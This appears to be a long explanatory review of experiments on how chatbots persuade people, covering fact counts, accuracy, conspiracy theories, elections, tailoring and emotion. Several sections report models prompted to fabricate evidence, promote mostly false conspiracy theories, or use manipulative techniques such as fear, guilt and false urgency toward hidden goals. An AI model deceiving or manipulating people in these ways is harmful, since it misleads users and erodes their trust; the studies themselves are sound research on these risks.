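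The coached debaters allow a closer look, because the same people argued before and after coaching. They made about 1.6 more claims per conversation than before. If the British estimate of 0.30 points per claim applied to them, their persuasive effect should have risen by

1.6 × 0.30 = 0.48 points

The change was 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5. This neither confirms nor excludes the prediction, because the interval also includes zero and a gain four times as large as predicted. Detecting a half-point difference takes about 25,000 conversations in each group, by the sample-size formula used earlier and assuming a standard deviation of 20 points, but the debaters held just over 1,000 in each round. Coaching also made their messages 19% longer, so even a clear improvement would not have isolated the effect of the claims.

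The comparison between the debaters and the capped models fits the theory less well. The debaters made 1.6 more claims, a 54% rise, which implies that they went from about 3 claims to about 4.6. The capped models made about 12 and were no more persuasive. At 0.30 points each, the 7.4 additional claims should have given the models a lead of 2.2 points, which is outside the interval for the actual difference. A lower value per claim would fit. The cap removed about 25 claims and lowered persuasion by 4.2 points, or 0.17 points per claim, and at that rate the models' expected lead is only about 1.2 points. But if the first few claims in a conversation have the largest effect, going from 5 to 12 should have added more than that. Expert debaters may persuade more with each claim than a model does, or may persuade in ways that a count of claims misses.

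### The cost in accuracy

Across all the experiments in Britain, 81% of the models' claims counted as accurate. The information prompt lowered this share, most of all for the newer models. For the March 2025 GPT-4o, it fell from 78% to 62%. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in the second experiment and from 82% to 72% in the third. More than half of Grok-3's claims were inaccurate.

Because the number of claims rose at the same time, people heard more true statements as well as many more false ones. A rough calculation for the March 2025 GPT-4o multiplies its average number of claims by the share that were accurate:

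- Other prompts: 9.4 × 0.78 ≈ 7 accurate claims and 2 inaccurate ones.
- Information prompt: 27.8 × 0.62 ≈ 17 accurate claims and between 10 and 11 inaccurate ones.

People seem unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, though they would come out better informed if they could. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

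One plausible reason for the fall in accuracy is that a model runs out of well-known facts on a topic and then adds details that it remembers badly or invents. The August 2024 GPT-4o fits this pattern, since it made only 11 claims with the information prompt and lost 5 percentage points of accuracy. The checking could also explain part of the fall, because obscure claims are harder to confirm with a web search than famous ones, and the human fact-checkers never tested the procedure on the models with the largest falls.

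Persuasiveness and inaccuracy also rose together when the prompt stayed the same. The reward model made the Llama models more persuasive and reduced their share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. After GPT-4o's developer trained it further between August 2024 and March 2025, its persuasive effect rose by 3.5 points and its accuracy fell by 12.5. But fine-tuning on successful conversations raised the Llama models' accuracy by 4.9 percentage points without making them less persuasive.

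### Does making things up help?

False claims might help persuade people, since a model that can invent evidence can always supply a statistic that fits its argument, or they might be a by-product of asking for so many claims. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in their second experiment by telling Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information. Compared with the ordinary information prompt, this raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.51 percentage points. Persuasion was 0.73 points lower, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .157). The 95% confidence interval implied by the p-value runs from about −1.7 to 0.3 points, so any benefit was very small.

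However, the prompt hardly changed what the model wrote. Conversations with the information prompt averaged about nine claims in that experiment, so an increase of 2.5 percentage points means about one additional false claim in every four conversations. In this test, permission to lie added little to a prompt that already asked for plenty of evidence. The test cannot show what would happen if a model lied freely, so it doesn't explain why Anthropic's deceptive prompt did well.

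Other analyses support the by-product explanation. Conditions with more inaccurate claims did not persuade better in any of the British experiments once the researchers had adjusted for the total number of claims. In the debater study, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and the total number of claims predicted the persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did (89% of the variation against 75%).

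### Telling a model to say only true things

Most political positions have some true facts in their favour, so a model arguing for one has little need to invent any. Arguing for a conspiracy theory using only true facts is harder. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then argued for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief again. In fact-checking, 91% of the theories were classified as false.

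In the first two studies, the prompt allowed the model to invent evidence. When arguing for a theory, a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief in it by 13.6 points, and the standard version raised it by 11.9. When arguing against a theory, they lowered belief by 12.1 and 12.9 points respectively. Arguing for the truth therefore had no clear advantage on average, although it produced more of the very large changes in belief.

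In the third study, the researchers withdrew this permission and told the standard model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Belief rose by only 4.55 points when the model argued for the theory. When it argued against the theory, belief fell by 11.0 points, which was not significantly less than before. Requiring a persuader to be truthful therefore reduces its effect much more when the facts are against its position.

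Participants were not randomly assigned to the truthful or the unrestricted model, which weakens the comparison. Each study recruited its own participants, and those in the third were on average 11 years younger than those in the second. The researchers also label the third study exploratory. Still, the drop of more than seven points is large, and the two groups started from the same kind of uncertainty.

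Some of the drop came from the model abandoning its task. It argued for the theory in 85% of conversations, down from 97%. In the rest it often started listing facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points. Where the model did comply, it kept 64% of the standard model's effect, or about 7.6 points. Combining the two kinds of conversation gives

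0.85 × 7.6 − 0.15 × 14.4 ≈ 4.3 points

which is close to the observed 4.55. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to non-compliance. By this arithmetic, though, weaker persuasion in the compliant conversations accounts for 4.3 points of it and non-compliance for only about 3. The true loss of persuasive power may be larger still, because the model probably complied more often on theories that have some true facts to support them.

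The truthful model made almost as many checkable claims as the unrestricted one, 12.0 per conversation against 12.6. In arguments for the theories, 5.9% of its claims were false, compared with 22.8% for the unrestricted model. The truthful model was also much less persuasive, which an explanation based only on the number of claims would not predict.

False claims do not fully explain the difference either. In the quarter of its conversations with the most accurate claims, the unrestricted standard model still raised belief by 11.5 points, about as much as it did overall. The truthful model raised belief by 5.1 points in its most accurate quarter. These quarters come from different studies and are not exactly equal in accuracy, but the gap suggests that the instruction also changed how the model argued. It may have added more context or argued for its conclusion less firmly. The truthful model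 still raised belief in theories that were mostly false. It could do so by choosing suggestive facts and omitting the ones that explain them, which a fact-checker who examines one claim at a time would not catch.

In a fourth study, newer models were again allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. False claims made up 41% of Claude's arguments for them, 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's, so the model that invented least was at least as persuasive as the other two. GPT-5.2 received the same prompt but argued against the theory in most conversations, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

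## Taking facts away: experiments on conspiracy beliefs and elections

In the British experiments, researchers asked models for more facts and measured how much that added to persuasion. In an ablation, researchers instead start with a persuasive conversation, remove one element, and measure how much of the effect disappears. If much of it disappears, either that element or something removed along with it mattered.

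The two designs are easy to confuse, because both seem to measure how much facts matter. They compare different prompts:

- Adding facts: effect of the information prompt − effect of the plain prompt
- Taking facts away: effect of an ordinary persuasion prompt − effect of the same prompt with facts forbidden

Forbidding facts removed more than half of the effect in experiments on conspiracy beliefs and elections, while the information prompt added only 2.3 points in Britain and had no clear advantage over the plain prompt in Chen and colleagues' study of college tuition. These results are compatible because a model with an ordinary persuasion prompt already uses plenty of facts, even when the prompt does not mention them. The ablation therefore compares almost no facts with a fair number, and the information prompt compares a fair number with a great many. Removing most facts can greatly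 weaken persuasion even if adding more does little to strengthen it.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In 2024, three psychologists reported that a short conversation with a chatbot lowered people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 13 to 17 points more than a chat about something else, and that the effect was about the same two months later. Good arguments may explain this, but people may also have trusted a machine that seemed neutral, liked having a patient listener, or been overwhelmed by the amount of text. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested these explanations by removing the features one at a time.

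The first study had 1,290 American participants. Each described a conspiracy theory they found credible and gave their reasons, and GPT-4 condensed the answer into one sentence. Participants rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 to 100. The analysis included only people whose initial rating was 50 or higher, and their average was 82. They then had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 and rated the sentence again.

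Four of the conditions differed in what the model had to do:

- The baseline prompt asked the model to talk the person out of the theory, and included their rating and their reasons. It resembles a plain prompt with personalisation.
- The just-the-facts prompt dropped the goal of persuading. It asked for an accurate account of the evidence, including a detailed answer to any claims the person had made.
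- The concise prompt was the baseline prompt with an added instruction to keep replies as brief as possible without making them unpersuasive.
- The no-facts prompt kept the goal but banned evidence, reasoning and alternative explanations. The model still had to make clear that it thought the theory was false.

The last column of the table counts only people who started above 50.

| Prompt | People | Fall in belief (95% interval) | Ended below 50 |
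|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 333 | 10.9 (8.7 to 13.1) | 16.5% |
| Just the facts | 127 | 11.6 (7.9 to 15.3) | 17.5% |
| Concise | 137 | 13.8 (9.6 to 18.1) | 19.5% |
| No facts | 129 | 3.8 (1.4 to 6.3) | 5.7% |

After adjustment for people's first ratings, forbidding facts reduced the effect by 7.2 points (interval 2.8 to 11.4), or about two thirds of the baseline effect. The true share lost may be higher, because the first study had no control group. In the second study, people who chatted about an unrelated subject lowered their ratings by 1.4 points. If the same drift occurred in the first study, persuasion accounted for only 2.4 points in the no-facts conversations, about a quarter of the 9.5 points in the baseline conversations.

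The model mostly followed the no-facts prompt, making 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other conditions. It instead used analogies, stories about false beliefs and appeals to emotion. In 91% of its opening messages, it asked participants to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims and first responders of 9/11.

Two other conditions kept the baseline prompt and changed only what participants read beforehand. Belief fell by 9.1 points when participants knew the AI would try to change their minds, and by 11.9 points when the instructions presented the conversation as a debate. Neither result differed detectably from the baseline, so the model did not need to seem neutral or friendly to reduce belief.

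### How large a difference could the study detect?

The sample-size formula used earlier assumed two groups of equal size. Rearranged for groups of different sizes, it gives the smallest difference that a study can reliably detect:

δ = 2.8 × σ × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

With the same assumed standard deviation of 20 points, the comparison between the baseline and just-the-facts groups could detect

2.8 × 20 × √(1/333 + 1/127) ≈ 5.8 points

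Costello and colleagues used the actual spread of the ratings to calculate the smallest detectable differences in their supplement, which were 6.2 points for "just the facts" and 6.8 for the concise prompt. Both are more than half of the baseline effect. The no-facts ratings varied less, so that comparison could detect a difference of 4.7 points, well below the observed 7.2.

"No detectable difference" is therefore a weak statement. The interval for the just-the-facts prompt runs from 3.7 points worse than the baseline to 4.9 points better. If dropping the goal of persuasion had reduced the effect by a third, the study would probably not have detected it. It also would not have detected a gain as small as the one from the information prompt in Britain. The data do rule out, with reasonable confidence, that any of these features accounts for most of the effect.

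The concise result is more informative, because its estimate is above the baseline and its interval allows a loss of at most 1.5 points. The instruction cut conversations from 1,226 words to 588 and from 26.2 factual claims to 17.7. If each claim were worth the 0.30 points estimated in Britain, the loss should have been

(26.2 − 17.7) × 0.30 ≈ 2.6 points

The two teams used different models to extract claims, so the comparison is rough. Still, it fits the British evidence that later claims add less than early ones. A model that makes 18 claims about a conspiracy theory someone believes has probably covered the points that person cares about.

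### What the 69% figure means

Costello and colleagues also tried to identify which change in the model's writing made the no-facts prompt so weak. GPT-4o rated the first message of each conversation for 16 strategies, which the researchers grouped into five families: facts and evidence, sources and experts, rapport, stories and metaphors, and appeals to harm and empathy. The analysis covered 659 participants, with 309 in the baseline condition, 111 in the just-the-facts condition, 123 in the concise condition and 116 in the no-facts condition.

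For each family, the statistical model of these data multiplies how much a prompt changed the use of that family by how strongly its use was associated with a fall in belief among people whose chatbot had the same prompt. A one-standard-deviation increase in facts and evidence was associated with a 4.9-point larger fall in belief, and the same increase in sources and experts with a 3.2-point larger fall. The estimates for rapport, stories, and appeals to harm and empathy were close to zero.

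By this method, using fewer facts and less evidence accounted for 11.1 points of lost persuasion under the no-facts prompt, or 69% of the sum across the five families. Less use of sources and experts accounted for most of the rest.

It is tempting to read this as "facts explain 69% of the drop", but the sum is much larger than the drop:

11.1 / 0.69 ≈ 16 points

The observed drop was about 7 points, and the entire baseline effect was 10.9. For the analysis to fit these figures, the no-facts prompt must also have increased persuasion by about 9 points in some way that the ratings did not capture. The analysis more likely overestimates the effect of facts. Participants chose their own theories, and a person who offers a specific, checkable reason gives the model more to rebut and may also be easier to convince. The ranking of the five families is more believable than the number of points estimated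 for each.

A second, more flexible analysis found that messages with more appeals to harm and empathy were associated with slightly smaller falls in belief. But it did not adjust for which prompt the model had, and the no-facts prompt produced more of these appeals. With that adjustment, the estimate was −0.8 points, with an interval from −2.6 to 0.9. These results give little reason to think that asking people to consider the victims either backfires or helps.

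Participants whose belief had fallen gave a similar account. They mostly credited facts and logic tailored to their claims, and far fewer mentioned the AI's trustworthiness or expertise. People do not always know what changed their minds, so this is supporting evidence at best.

### One message instead of a conversation

In a second study with 903 people and a newer model, GPT-5.2, Costello and colleagues tested the effect of removing the dialogue. Belief fell by 14.6 points in the group that had the usual three rounds of dialogue and by 11.8 points in the group that instead read a single message responding to their reasons. It fell by 1.4 points in a control group that talked about firefighters, the medical system, or cats and dogs.

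Relative to the control group, the single message had about 79% of the full conversation's effect, with an interval from 58% to 101%. The conversation was therefore about 27% more effective, compared with 41% to 52% in the British experiments, though the interval barely includes the possibility that it had no advantage. More people dropped out of the conversation (5.1%) than the single message (0.8%). If all the dropouts had kept their original beliefs, the conversation's lead would shrink from 2.9 points to 2.2.

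Most of the effect remained with a single message, which can give a factual answer to what the person wrote but can't build a relationship or wear down objections.

### Candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland

Elections are a harder test than conspiracy theories because both sides have some evidence, while a chatbot arguing against a conspiracy theory usually has the evidence on its side. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to a chatbot that argued for one of two leading candidates: Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre in Canada, and Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki in Poland. The conversation centred on the policy issue each participant had called most important.

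An American experiment did the same for Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, with different instructions depending on whether the participant already supported the candidate. According to a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), the models were explicitly told to remain truthful.

Participants rated their preference between the two candidates on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after talking to a chatbot. The effect is the gap between people whose chatbot supported one candidate and people whose chatbot supported the other, so it combines persuasion in both directions. A gap of 10 points means that each chatbot moved people by about 5.

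In the Canadian and Polish experiments, but not the American one, some chatbots were prompted to avoid facts, evidence and reasoned argument.

| Country | People | Gap, ordinary prompt | Gap, facts forbidden | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 | not tested | – |
| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 | 4.2 | 59% |
| Poland | 2,118 | 9.9 | 2.2 | 78% |

The drop was 5.9 points in Canada, with an interval from 2.5 to 9.3, and 7.7 points in Poland, with an interval from 3.7 to 11.8. These overlap so much that the difference between the countries may be chance. Both losses are close to the two thirds in the conspiracy study, despite the different subject, scale and models. (The Canadian chatbots ran on GPT, DeepSeek and Llama models, and the Polish ones on GPT and DeepSeek.)

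The results for votes are less clear. The pro-Poilievre chatbot raised the share of people who said they would vote for him by 7.2 percentage points with the ordinary prompt and by 2.5 points when it was forbidden to use facts. For Carney, the difference between the prompts was smaller and not statistically significant, and in Poland the prompt made no significant difference to stated first-round votes. These are yes-or-no outcomes, so the samples may have been too small to detect a difference.

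The American data offer indirect evidence, because some conversations were about policy and others about the candidates' personal qualities. The published regression implies a gap of about 3.8 points for policy and 2.0 for personality. Policy gives a model more facts to use, but it also differs from personality in many other ways. The American gap was small overall, probably because most people had firm views of Harris and Trump. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) highlights the gap's largest component: the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her after about six minutes.

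Lin and colleagues found a 22.7-point gap between chatbots arguing for and against a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, which few people had spent years arguing about. That figure comes from only 193 people, none with extreme views.

Participants volunteered for these studies, according to an expert comment published by Science Media Centre Spain, and knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia. Both are good reasons not to expect the same effects in a real campaign. They matter less for the comparison between prompts, because the groups with and without facts were equally self-selected and forewarned.

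### Did the ban on facts spoil the conversation?

Suppose someone who believes 9/11 was an inside job asks why a tower that no plane hit also collapsed. With the baseline prompt, the model can explain what the fires did to the building. The no-facts prompt rules out any explanation or reasoning about the question, so the model can only repeat that the theory is false and change the subject. A listener could fairly conclude that the model has no answer.

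If the model often dodged questions, that would account for part of the drop in persuasion, and the drop would overstate how much facts contribute. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt removed several features at once. The prompt in the election experiments did too. Ratings of those conversations show less evidence, fewer questions that made people reflect, and fewer replies to likely objections.

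Some versions of this objection can be tested, because other conditions also removed a great deal. The just-the-facts prompt lowered rapport by 1.4 standard deviations and the concise prompt lowered it by 1.1, but neither detectably weakened the effect. The debate framing also made the exchange less friendly, again without detectably weakening the effect. The no-facts prompt left rapport unchanged, so a colder conversation can't explain why the effect was weaker in that condition. Shorter replies are also an unlikely explanation, given the result of the concise prompt.

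In the Polish election experiment, removing personalisation narrowed the gap between the two chatbots by 1.6 points, which was not significant, while forbidding facts narrowed it by 7.7 points. The difference between these two reductions is about three times its standard error, by a rough calculation from the published regression. So some restrictions on the model reduce its persuasiveness more than others.

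Evasive answers might also make people trust AI less. In Canada, Lin and colleagues found no significant effect of the no-facts prompt on trust, although the estimate for the pro-Poilievre chatbot was a drop of about 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. One bad conversation may not change a person's general opinion of AI much.

These tests rule out the objection that the no-facts conversations were worse in every respect, but the loss of persuasive effect could still come from missing facts, missing logic, or the model's failure to respond to the person's arguments. Every condition that kept its effect also let the model answer those arguments. No condition banned specific facts while allowing the model to reason, and none made it evasive while it still had facts to use.

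The two conspiracy studies offer a hint that logic matters. GPT-5.2 reduced belief more in the second study than GPT-4 did in the first, even though specific facts made up a smaller share of its claims (37% against 47%). Logical inferences made up a larger share (16% against 4%). The studies also used different participants and models, so the difference in persuasion may have other causes.

In Poland, the pro-Nawrocki chatbot seemed to backfire when it argued without facts. Support for Nawrocki fell by 3.3 points among his own supporters. Lin and colleagues treat this as an effect of the conversation, and a weak defence of a candidate may well put off people who like him. But supporters start near the top of the scale and have more room to move down than up, so some decline would be likely even after a conversation about an unrelated topic. Without a control group, it is impossible to say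 how much of the drop the chatbot caused.

The drop in persuasion could also understate what the facts contributed, because a model that can't use facts writes stories and appeals to feeling instead, and these may persuade some people. In the conspiracy data, these substitutes had almost no association with belief change, so the drop is more likely to overstate the effect of facts alone than to understate it.

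## Appeals to identity, values and emotion

When prompts forbade facts, models had to rely on stories and appeals to feeling, and their persuasive effect fell by more than half. But a prompt can allow facts and still tell the model to tailor its case to the listener's age, religion or party, build on the listener's values, or make the listener feel afraid or guilty. In the best experiments, tailoring added little or nothing to a good generic argument. Researchers have tested emotional prompts much less.

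### One generic message against three elaborate approaches

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, compared tailoring and conversation against a single generic message. They ran two experiments in May 2024 and registered their predictions beforehand. The first, with 1,862 American participants, was about immigration. The second, with 1,819, was about social and political views in school classrooms, including how far the government should stop teachers from bringing their own views into class.

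Participants answered three policy questions, and GPT-4 then argued against their position. Someone who wanted fewer immigrants, for example, received a case for admitting more. People with neutral views were supposed to get one side or the other at random, but a programming error in the immigration study gave them all the pro-immigration side. Four groups of just over 300 people each received a different treatment:

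- The generic message was the strongest case GPT-4 could write without knowing anything about the reader.
- For the microtargeted message, GPT-4 received the reader's age, gender, ethnicity, religion, income, occupation, education, location and politics. The prompt told it to tailor the message without mentioning these details.
- In the interactive argument, GPT-4 argued its case over six turns of conversation. It had the same personal details and a list of persuasive tactics.
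- In the motivational interview, GPT-4 also had six turns and the personal details, but the prompt told it to ask questions and not to introduce new arguments.

Two control groups either chatted or read about board games. Their results did not differ, so the researchers combined them.

The largest possible change in a person's attitude was 2 units on the study's scale, and the treatments typically produced between 0.05 and 0.08 units more change than the control:

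0.05 / 2 = 2.5 points, and 0.08 / 2 = 4 points

Argyle and colleagues found that the generic message, the microtargeted message and the interactive argument had effects of about the same size. The motivational interview was often the weakest approach, and it had no significant effect on immigration. The results were similar for willingness to vote for a candidate with the model's position. When the researchers grouped participants by starting opinion, no approach clearly beat the others in any group. They had predicted that the generic message would do worst, followed by the microtargeted message, the interactive argument and the motivational interview.

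The researchers calculated that the experiments could reliably detect differences of more than about 1.5 points between treatments. This rules out the large gains that theories of tailoring predict, but not small ones, and a gain of 1.5 points on an effect of 3 points would be a 50% improvement.

The same limit matters for the finding about conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the 41% to 52% advantage of conversation in Britain as a sharp contrast with the American result. But on a static message worth 3 points, an advantage of that size is only

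3 × 0.41 = 1.2 points to 3 × 0.52 = 1.6 points

which the American experiments could easily have missed. Some real disagreement may remain, because the single messages sometimes did better than the conversations. The conversations also differed. Americans had to complete six turns, while British participants could leave after two, and those who stayed longer presumably wanted to.

Even the generic prompt cast the model as an expert in persuasive messages and gave it a series of steps to follow. The study therefore compares tailoring with a carefully prompted generic message, and a bare request to persuade might have done worse.

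### Why tailored messages can end up saying the same thing

To see what the treatments had changed, Argyle and colleagues had a model summarise the main argument of each text in one sentence. The full texts differed clearly between treatments, but the summaries overlapped heavily, so GPT-4 had mostly changed how it presented its arguments rather than the arguments themselves.

That may be why the personal details helped so little. Suppose the best argument for more immigration is that hospitals need staff, and it works about equally well on a young Democrat in Boston and a retired Republican in Texas. Telling a model which of them it is addressing would then not make it more persuasive. Tailoring helps only if people respond to different arguments and the model can predict from their details who will respond to which. Age and religion may be poor guides to that, even when they predict how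 someone votes.

The experiments also measured whether people saw their opponents as reasonable and worthy of respect. Opinions moved closer together, but respect rose only in the two conversational treatments on schools, where the model often argued for tolerance of different views. Argyle and colleagues suspect that this argument caused the increase. If so, someone who wants to reduce hostility between political camps should ask a model to argue for tolerance directly rather than rely on agreement about policy.

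### Motivational interviewing

Motivational interviewing is a counselling method in which the interviewer asks open questions and reflects the answers back, so that people voice their own reasons for changing. Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, notes that therapists often use it to help people find the motivation to change their behaviour. The method appeals to persuaders because people tend to argue back when someone challenges a strongly held opinion, and they have less to argue with when they supply the reasons themselves. A model trying to soften someone's opposition to immigration might ask about immigrants they have worked with, and then how those experiences fit with their views.

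The method may have done poorly in politics because the model could not introduce arguments, so people learned nothing new from it. Its messages were nearly the same whether it was trying to move people to the left or to the right. The method also depends on the listener having doubts or contrary experiences to talk about, and a person who has neither can answer every question without changing their view at all.

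Deep canvassing, which draws out a person's views at length before offering arguments, did worse than the plain prompt in Britain. Two methods built on listening have now disappointed in two countries, with different models and issues. This is good evidence against using them to change political opinions in a short text conversation with a chatbot, but much weaker evidence about human canvassers and therapists. As Hackenburg and colleagues point out, people may see a machine as less empathetic, which would particularly hinder these methods.

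### How much a model gains from knowing its listener

The British experiments are large enough to measure gains that the American ones could not detect. They tested personalisation in three ways:

- In the prompting version, the model received the participant's first rating and their written explanation of it.
- In the fine-tuning version, the researchers trained models on conversations that came with this information and nine further details, such as age, gender and party.
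- In the reward-model version, the model that selected replies also had all of this information.

Averaged over the three methods, personalisation added 0.43 points, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64. The effect without it was 8.5 points, so the relative gain was

0.43 / 8.5 = 0.05, or 5%

No personalisation method added more than 1 point in any of the experiments, so the average is a reasonable guide to the effect of personalising by prompt, even though it includes two methods that require training. Asking for facts and evidence added about five times as much as personalisation.

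The written explanation told the model exactly why the person held their view, so it should have been more useful than demographic details. But a model without it could learn much the same thing from the conversation. Someone who opposes a higher minimum wage because it might close their local pub will probably mention the pub within a turn or two. Even a generic prompt therefore produces some tailoring, and the 0.43 points are what knowing the person's reasons from the start adds to it.

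### A debate study and its correction

A smaller experiment appeared to find a far greater benefit. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans hold short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The opponent was either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent saw the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

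The study compared its results with a baseline of debates between two people without personal details. It measured changes in odds, which are the chance that an outcome happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. GPT-4 with personal details raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2% (interval 26.0% to 160.7%). Without the details, it raised them by 21.9%, but this could easily be chance because the interval ran from −16.2% to 77.3%. Human opponents with the details did slightly worse than those without them, but this difference could also be chance.

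None of these figures directly compares GPT-4 with and without the details. For that, one set of odds has to be divided by the other:

1.812 / 1.219 = 1.487

so the details raised the odds by 48.7%. The original paper reported this difference as significant, with a p-value of 0.04. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in an *Author Correction*, explained that this was a calculation error. The correct p-value is 0.07, and the interval runs from −2.9% to 127.6%. They now write that the comparison cannot establish whether personalisation gives GPT-4 an additional advantage.

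To see how wide that interval is, suppose that half of the people who debate GPT-4 end up agreeing with it when it has no personal details about them. With those details, the best estimate is that 60% would agree, but the interval runs from 49% to 69%, so the technique could be useless or very powerful.

The corrected paper still concludes that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than humans did. This is plausible but not well supported, since neither GPT-4 nor the human debaters showed a statistically significant gain from it. The humans also had only three or four minutes for each stage of the debate and no extra time to study their opponent's details.

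GPT-4's lead over the human debaters may not come entirely from its arguments. Participants correctly identified it as an AI about three quarters of the time, and those who thought their opponent was an AI moved further towards its position. Perhaps they found it easier to concede to a machine, or good arguments made them think they were facing one. When the researchers adjusted for these beliefs, the lead of GPT-4 given personal details shrank from 81.2% to 70.2%, so the beliefs account for little of it.

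### Which estimate deserves more weight

| Study | What the model knew | Comparison | Gain from personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argyle and colleagues | Demographics and politics | Generic message | None detected |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | First rating and reasons, plus demographics for trained models | No personal information | 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64) |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic details | GPT-4 without the details | 48.7% higher odds (−2.9% to 127.6%) |

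The British estimate deserves the most weight. It comes from a direct comparison between models with and without personal information, and its interval is narrow. It also held up across several methods and experiments. The debate study had only 150 debates in each combination of opponent and information, once its three groups of topics are pooled. The width of its interval implies a standard error of about 0.217 on the logarithm of the odds ratio, so the smallest gain it could reliably detect was

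exp(2.8 × 0.217) ≈ 1.84

or an 84% increase in the odds. An experiment of this size will usually miss a modest benefit.

The results are also compatible. If the standard deviation of British ratings is 20 points, a gain of 0.43 points is about 0.02 standard deviations, which corresponds to roughly 4% higher odds. That is well inside the interval from the debate study. It would have been invisible to Argyle and colleagues too. To detect 0.43 points instead of 1.5, they would have needed

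(1.5 / 0.43)² ≈ 12

times as many people.

Personal details were probably more useful in the debates. The computer assigned each participant a side, so what people wrote did not reveal what they believed. GPT-4 could also write only one or two sentences per stage, so it was important to pick the right argument at once, and demographic details may have been its best clue. In an ordinary conversation, people say what they think and the model has room for several arguments, so the British setting is a better guide to how much a chatbot would gain from personal details.

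GPT-4's style hardly changed when it had the details, so Salvi and colleagues suggest that it used them to choose different issues to raise. The summaries in the American experiments indicate the opposite. Someone could test this suggestion by having people classify the arguments in both sets of debates without telling them which model had the details.

### Personality, party and moral values

Demographic details are a crude way to tailor a message. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), messages that ChatGPT wrote to match people's psychological profiles were significantly more influential than messages without such tailoring. The seven studies were small, with 1,788 people in total, or about 255 each. The advantage was clearer in ratings of the messages than in willingness to pay or donate.

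Personality may be a better basis for tailoring than age or party, or the results may differ because the studies measured different outcomes. The British experiments did not give models a personality profile, so we cannot use their small estimate to tell which explanation is right. A large experiment would need to compare matched messages, mismatched messages and messages written without a profile. Without the last group, matched messages could seem to help only because mismatched ones were less persuasive than untailored ones.

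Appeals to group identity have done poorly so far. Neither GPT-4's partisan role-play nor the British norms prompt, both described earlier, consistently increased persuasiveness.

Moral reframing, which argues for a position in terms of the listener's own values, also did worse than the plain prompt in Britain, perhaps partly because the model has to guess what those values are. If it makes a patriotic case for foreign aid to someone who cares mainly about waste, it spends part of the conversation on a point that means little to them. Moral reframing might do better if participants first filled in a questionnaire about their values, but that would test reframing and personalisation together.

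### Adding and removing emotional language

Emotion is harder to isolate than tailoring, because a moving text usually makes different points from a dry one. An emotional argument for stricter speed limits might describe a child's death, while a dry one might cite casualty figures. If the emotional argument persuaded more people, the reason could be the emotion, the particular example or the lack of figures.

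Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, used a language model to make existing arguments more or less emotional while keeping their stance, then had people judge how convincing the versions were. In more than half of cases, the change in emotional intensity did not affect their judgment. When it did, more emotion helped more often than it hurt.

This is mild evidence that emotional language can make an argument seem better, but the study measured how convincing the arguments seemed, not whether they changed attitudes. Readers may distrust an obvious attempt to upset them and still end up more worried about the issue.

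The debate study offers a hint to the contrary. The human debaters told more stories and appealed more to similarity and trust, while GPT-4 relied more on logic and factual knowledge, yet the humans were no more persuasive. But they also differed from GPT-4 in speed, knowledge and writing skill, so the comparison provides little evidence about storytelling itself. Salvi and colleagues propose prompting GPT-4 to argue more like the humans, which would be a much better test.

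### Telling a model which manipulative techniques to use

Google DeepMind's experiments with Gemini 3 Pro come closer to testing a prompt for emotional pressure. Akbulut and colleagues compared the prompt that named manipulative techniques with one that gave the model the hidden goal but no techniques, and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

The researchers tracked eight techniques. Appeals to fear and guilt work through emotion, while speaking ill of other groups and pressing people to conform work through identity. The other four are making false promises, creating false urgency, making people doubt their surroundings, and making them doubt their own perception.

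The experiments covered three subjects. In public policy, the model argued for or against a proposal. In finance, it tried to influence how people divided a hypothetical sum, £1,000 in the British version, between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, it recommended one of two fictitious supplements. The more effective supplement carried a higher risk of side effects.

Naming the techniques changed what the model wrote. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one of them, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the goal. The effect on people was much less consistent. For each subject, the researchers tested whether people's existing leaning grew stronger, whether they switched sides, and whether they made each of two kinds of commitment, one of which involved money.

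- In public policy, the two prompts did not differ significantly on any outcome.
- In finance, naming the techniques made people more likely to strengthen an existing leaning, but not to switch sides or commit money.
- In health, it made people more likely to switch sides.

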